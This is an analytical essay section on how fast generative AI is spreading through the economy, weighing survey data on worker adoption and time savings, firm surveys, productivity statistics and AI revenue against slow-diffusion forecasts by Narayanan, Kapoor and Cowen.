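Narayanan and Kapoor say that a breakthrough in AI's abilities should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, because they expect slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly. They also say the core of their thesis is so weak a claim that many readers find it almost tautological. This makes it hard to test with benchmarks or a count of people who have tried a chatbot. But events could prove wrong their claim that the economic effects will take decades. It would count against them if large organisations in many industries redesigned their work around AI within a few years and output per hour then clearly rose, especially in medicine or law, where they expect the limits to be tightest. They have also made one near-term prediction, that the world in 2027 will look "pretty much like the world in 2025", and they concede that they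 are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

Cowen's forecast is easier to check because it contains a number. One good year would prove little, since growth varies by more than half a point for many reasons, but several years of growth well above 2.5% without another obvious cause would suggest that the bottlenecks were weaker than he thought. The survey could give an earlier sign. Under the survey paper's assumptions, AI would add a full point to growth each year only if wage-weighted time savings rose by about 1.75% of work hours every year. Those savings reached 1.9% in the first two years combined, so they would have to grow nearly twice as fast, and workers would have to use the time to produce more.

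Either version of the slow-diffusion view could also be wrong without the other being wrong. If AI added nothing measurable to growth over the next ten years, Cowen's forecast would be wrong, but Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that electricity took nearly forty years.

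## New evidence on depth of use and output, 2025 to 2026

Bick and colleagues have repeated their survey every quarter since 2024. In the latest wave, in August 2026, 60.8% of working-age adults used generative AI and 40.5% of workers used it for their job, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*. Workers used AI in 5.3% of all work hours, and it saved time equal to 2.1% of all work hours.

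### Nine waves of the survey

The earlier waves come from three public data series. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, covers all adults, and its companion, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, covers workers. The third, from FRED, measures time savings.

| Wave | Adults using generative AI | Workers using it for their job | Work hours saved |
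|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 44.6% | 33.3% | not asked |
| November 2024 | 46.3% | 31.0% | 1.4% |
| February 2025 | 48.0% | 32.7% | 1.6% |
| May 2025 | 51.9% | 35.1% | 1.8% |
| August 2025 | 54.5% | 37.4% | 1.7% |
| November 2025 | 55.9% | 40.7% | 2.0% |
| February 2026 | 57.9% | 43.4% | 2.2% |
| May 2026 | 61.8% | 45.2% | 2.2% |
| August 2026 | 60.8% | 40.5% | 2.1% |

Use at work rose for six waves in a row and then fell by almost five percentage points. With about 3,500 workers in each wave, sampling error alone could easily produce a difference of two points between waves, or perhaps three given the weighting, but not five. There was no similar dip in August 2025. No documented change of wording would explain the fall, and the known changes to the survey all came earlier.

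Either the August sample was unusual or some people did stop using AI at work, and one survey wave isn't enough to tell which. Even if the August figure is accurate, it is a rise of three points in a year, compared with four the year before, which would mean that growth has slowed but not yet stopped.

The tracker also reports that AI reached "similar levels of adoption at work (~44%)" in a third of the time the PC took. It dates both this figure and the 40.5% to August 2026 and doesn't explain the difference. The 44% may be left over from an earlier wave, since it is close to the February figure. If 40.5% is the right level, AI's lead over the PC is somewhat smaller, because the PC passed 40% before it passed 44%.

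The level of use is less certain than the trend. According to The Washington Times (2026), the Federal Reserve's household survey found in October 2025 that one in four workers used generative AI on the job. Bick and colleagues estimated 40.7% a month later. The Federal Reserve's survey recruits people from randomly chosen addresses, so the gap adds to existing concern that volunteers for online panels are unusually keen on AI, though differences in the questions may explain part of it. But *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate closer to the higher figure. In its survey of 38,375 adults in the summer of 2026, 45% of workers used AI for work at least once a month.

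### More users, but not more use per user

Bick and colleagues find that average weekly hours of AI use per work user have been flat since November 2024, with a mild increase only in use outside work. From then to May 2026, the share of work hours saved rose by 54% and the share of workers using AI rose by 46%, so time saved per user grew by only about 5%. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that the share of work hours involving AI rose from 4.1% to 6.3% by May 2026 and concludes that existing users are "leaning on it more heavily", but the survey doesn't show this.

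Even with a flat average, early adopters could be using AI more heavily if newcomers use it less. But for the economy as a whole, nearly all the growth in time savings has come from new users. This matters for the slow-diffusion view because the economy will eventually run out of non-users.

If AI users still out-earn other workers by as much as they did in late 2024, time savings of 2.1% imply a potential productivity gain of about 1.6%, under the same assumptions that produced the 1.1% estimate for that period. The potential gain has therefore grown by about 0.3 percentage points a year since November 2024, or 0.4 if the calculation stops in May 2026, compared with about 0.55 points a year over the first two years after ChatGPT's release. On the survey's figures, AI's potential contribution to annual growth has fallen below the half point that Cowen forecasts, and the actual contribution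 would be smaller still because some workers don't use the time they save to produce more.

This calculation can miss growth in savings among heavy users, because the highest answer respondents can choose is "more than 4 additional hours" a week. Someone who went from saving five hours to saving twenty would give the same answer in both waves. These users may matter most, since Lazer and colleagues found that the 9% of workers who say AI saves them eight or more hours a week account for more than half of all the hours saved. A third of workers, including that 9%, say they save at least one hour. If the 9% saved only eight hours each and the rest of that third only one, the average saving across all workers would be about 2.4% of a 40-hour week, already above the 2.1% on the tracker. All these figures depend on people estimating their own savings, which METR's trial found they do badly.

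### Where use is shallow

In a 2026 paper, Bick, Blandin, Deming and Tyler Schumacher studied what people use AI for. They pooled four survey waves from August 2025 to May 2026, with nearly 14,000 workers. Respondents typed in their job title, and the survey matched it to an occupation in O*NET, a government-sponsored database of about 2,000 work tasks. Each respondent saw the ten most important tasks for that occupation, ticked the ones they did (4.7 on average) and marked those they regularly used AI for.

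Bick and colleagues put these answers into a simple formula for the effect on output:

ΔY/Y = Σ ωₜ × aₜ × gₜ

For each task *t*, *ω* is its share of all work in the economy, *a* is the share of people doing the task who use AI for it, and *g* is how much AI raises those users' productivity on it. If a task made up 2% of all work, half the people doing it used AI, and AI made them 30% more productive, the economy would gain 0.3% from that task. The new questions measure *a* directly but only approximate *ω*, because they count how many people do a task, not how much time those people spend on it.

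In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. A majority use it in only 40% of occupations, and for fewer than 3% of tasks. Among computer and information research scientists, 87% use AI for something, but the most AI-assisted task in the economy, reading documents to gather technical information, has a usage rate of only 61%. Workers in the same occupation evidently use AI for different parts of the job. For ten tasks, including driving trucks and preparing treatment areas for patients, nobody reported using it.

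This "widespread but shallow" pattern supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that adoption is far from complete, though it doesn't by itself show that further adoption will be slow.

Some of the gaps between predicted and actual use seem to reflect the institutional barriers described in the argument for slow diffusion. A standard measure of what AI could do in each occupation predicts that 61% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants use AI, but only 17% do. Bick and colleagues point to sensitive records, privacy rules and the consequences of errors. In other occupations, use is higher than predicted. Among special education teachers it is 71%, against a predicted 39%, and among laundry and dry-cleaning workers it is 49%, against 21%. They suggest that people adopt AI more readily when they have freedom in how they do their work, which fits the earlier evidence that much of the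 spread was informal.

AI use depends more on the worker than on the task, however. The task alone explains about 11% of the variation in whether workers use AI for it, and adding the worker's identity raises that to 44%. Age, education, race and sex account for very little of the difference between workers.

Bick and colleagues think learning is part of the reason, because people who have worked out how to use AI for one task find it easier to try it on another. Those who were already using AI six months earlier use it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users in similar jobs. But enthusiasts start early and also use AI for more tasks, which would produce the same pattern without any learning.

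To get around this, Bick and colleagues predict each person's AI use on their other tasks from how much other people use AI for those tasks. A worker whose job includes a lot of data analysis, for example, gets a high prediction whatever their own attitude to AI. When the mix of someone's other tasks raises their AI use on those tasks by ten percentage points, their use on the task in question rises by 5 to 7 points. A similar test suggests that using AI at work also leads people to use it at home.

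The method assumes that, within a broad occupational group, keen users don't choose tasks that suit AI. This is questionable, since a keen analyst may well volunteer for the data work. Narrower groups would make the assumption more plausible but would leave too little variation for the test to work. If learning spreads in this way, adoption will deepen within jobs even without better models or new rules, and the flat hours per user would be the more surprising result.

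AI companies' chat logs can also show what people use AI for, and they don't depend on memory. But they agree poorly with the survey and with one another. More than 15% of ChatGPT messages in OpenAI's data are classified as editing written material, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that task. A lawyer who asks a chatbot to tidy up a contract is drafting a legal document, but software that classifies the request from its text alone may label it editing. The logs also exclude people who don't use AI, so they can't show how shallow adoption is.

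### Looking for an effect on output

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Of these firms, 69% used AI. More than two thirds of the executives used it themselves in a typical week, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. Most executives reported that AI had no effect on their firm over the previous three years, with 89% seeing none on productivity (sales per employee) and more than 90% seeing none on employment.

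This is good evidence against large effects up to that point, but weaker evidence against small ones. Sales per employee move by several per cent a year for many reasons, and few executives could detect a 1% gain from AI. They also wouldn't see the time that employees save and use for themselves.

The same executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, with output up 0.8% and employment down 0.7%, so about half of the predicted productivity gain would come from employing fewer people. Employees in the survey expect AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5%. The executives' productivity forecast works out to just under half a percentage point a year, almost exactly Cowen's guess. US executives are more optimistic, expecting a gain of 2.25%, or three quarters of a point a year.

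Researchers in Denmark can link survey answers to official records of pay and hours, which is a harder test than asking managers. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024. The survey covered 11 occupations in which chatbots should be useful, such as accounting, journalism and teaching. They compared how pay and hours changed after chatbots arrived for users and non-users, and for workers whose employers did and did not encourage chatbot use. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time, but there was no significant effect on pay or recorded hours in any occupation, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 1%.

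So most of the reported savings had not shown up in workers' pay or recorded hours. Output could still have risen if people did more in the same hours and employers kept the gains. The study covers the first two years of chatbots, before most firms had tools that could carry out long tasks by themselves.

National statistics measure output per hour directly, but they don't show what caused it to change. The St. Louis Fed update of November 2025 notes that US labour productivity outside farming grew by about 2.2% a year between late 2022 and mid-2025, up from 1.4% a year in 2015–2019. By mid-2025 productivity was about 1.9 percentage points ahead of the earlier trend. Bick, Blandin and Deming put the potential gain from AI at up to 1.3% by then. Even if all of that gain had reached output, it would not explain the whole increase, unless AI brings large benefits that the time-savings question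 misses. The baseline also matters, because growth was weak in the late 2010s and 2.2% is close to the average since the 1940s.

The paper compares industries to look for AI's part in this. Industries where workers report saving more time with AI also tended to see productivity grow faster relative to their own earlier trend. This would be expected if AI were raising output, but the comparison covers only about twenty industries, and the heaviest users, such as software, differ from the rest in many other ways, so their productivity growth might have sped up without AI.

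The industry figures are also noisy. In FRED's data, time savings in administrative and support services rise from 1.3% in one quarter to 3.5% in the next. Poleg, who charts the same data, averages three quarters at a time because the samples for single industries are so small. Random noise usually hides a real correlation and seldom creates a false one. The more serious problem is that the industries differ in other ways, so the comparison justifies further research but doesn't measure AI's effect.

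### Spending, revenue and agents

Narayanan and Kapoor objected in 2025 that adopting AI meant less than buying a PC because AI was so cheap. Evidence that firms pay for AI partly answers this objection. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses in the Ramp AI Index paid for an AI product in September 2026. Ramp handles company spending, so the index records payments rather than survey answers. Adoption was highest in information and finance, and lowest in construction and in hotels and restaurants. During 2026, Anthropic overtook OpenAI as the provider paid by the most firms.

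Ramp's customers aren't a random sample of firms, though. According to a Federal Reserve note summarised by Gowder, the Census Bureau's much broader survey put adoption at about 18% of firms at the end of 2025, barely a quarter of the executives' figure. The Census figure was 5.4% in early 2024, so adoption has grown even after allowing for a change of method in late 2025. Ramp's index also counts a firm with one subscription the same as a firm that has rebuilt its operations around AI.

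Revenue is a better measure of depth because heavy users pay more. According to Benjamin Todd's "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it" (October 2026), superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, they had reached $100 billion by July. Revenue on that scale makes it unlikely that most use is idle curiosity. But it comes from customers all over the world, and even if it all came from the US, it would equal only about 0.3% of US GDP. Revenue also reflects what buyers expect to gain, which may differ from what they actually gain.

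The heaviest use is inside the AI companies. OpenAI reported in "Research acceleration: The jagged frontier" (November 2026) that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. Researchers give much of this work to agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks without waiting for further prompts. In October, agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code that serves models to users. Few firms have OpenAI's expertise or get AI at cost, so these figures are weak evidence about the average office. They do support Alexander's point that the adopters who matter most for AI progress may be nothing like the average adopter.

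Agents also create a problem for the survey. It asks how long people spent "actively using" generative AI, which made sense when using AI meant typing into a chatbot and reading the reply. Suppose an engineer spends five minutes giving an agent instructions, goes to meetings for three hours and then spends ten minutes checking the result. The engineer would correctly report fifteen minutes. If the same job used to take an hour with a chatbot, measured intensity has fallen by three quarters even though the AI has done much more of the work. Respondents can also easily miss AI features built into other software, which is why Bick and colleagues treat their adoption figures as a lower bound.

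Workers report time saved as how much longer their work would have taken without AI, so this measure should capture some of what the question about active use misses. If many workers were handing long jobs to agents, time saved should be rising relative to time spent using AI, and could even exceed it. In the national figures, time saved has stayed between a third and two fifths of the hours of use since the series began. That suggests agents were still rare in ordinary jobs in August 2026, although the survey's top answer is too low to record the full savings of the people most likely to use them.
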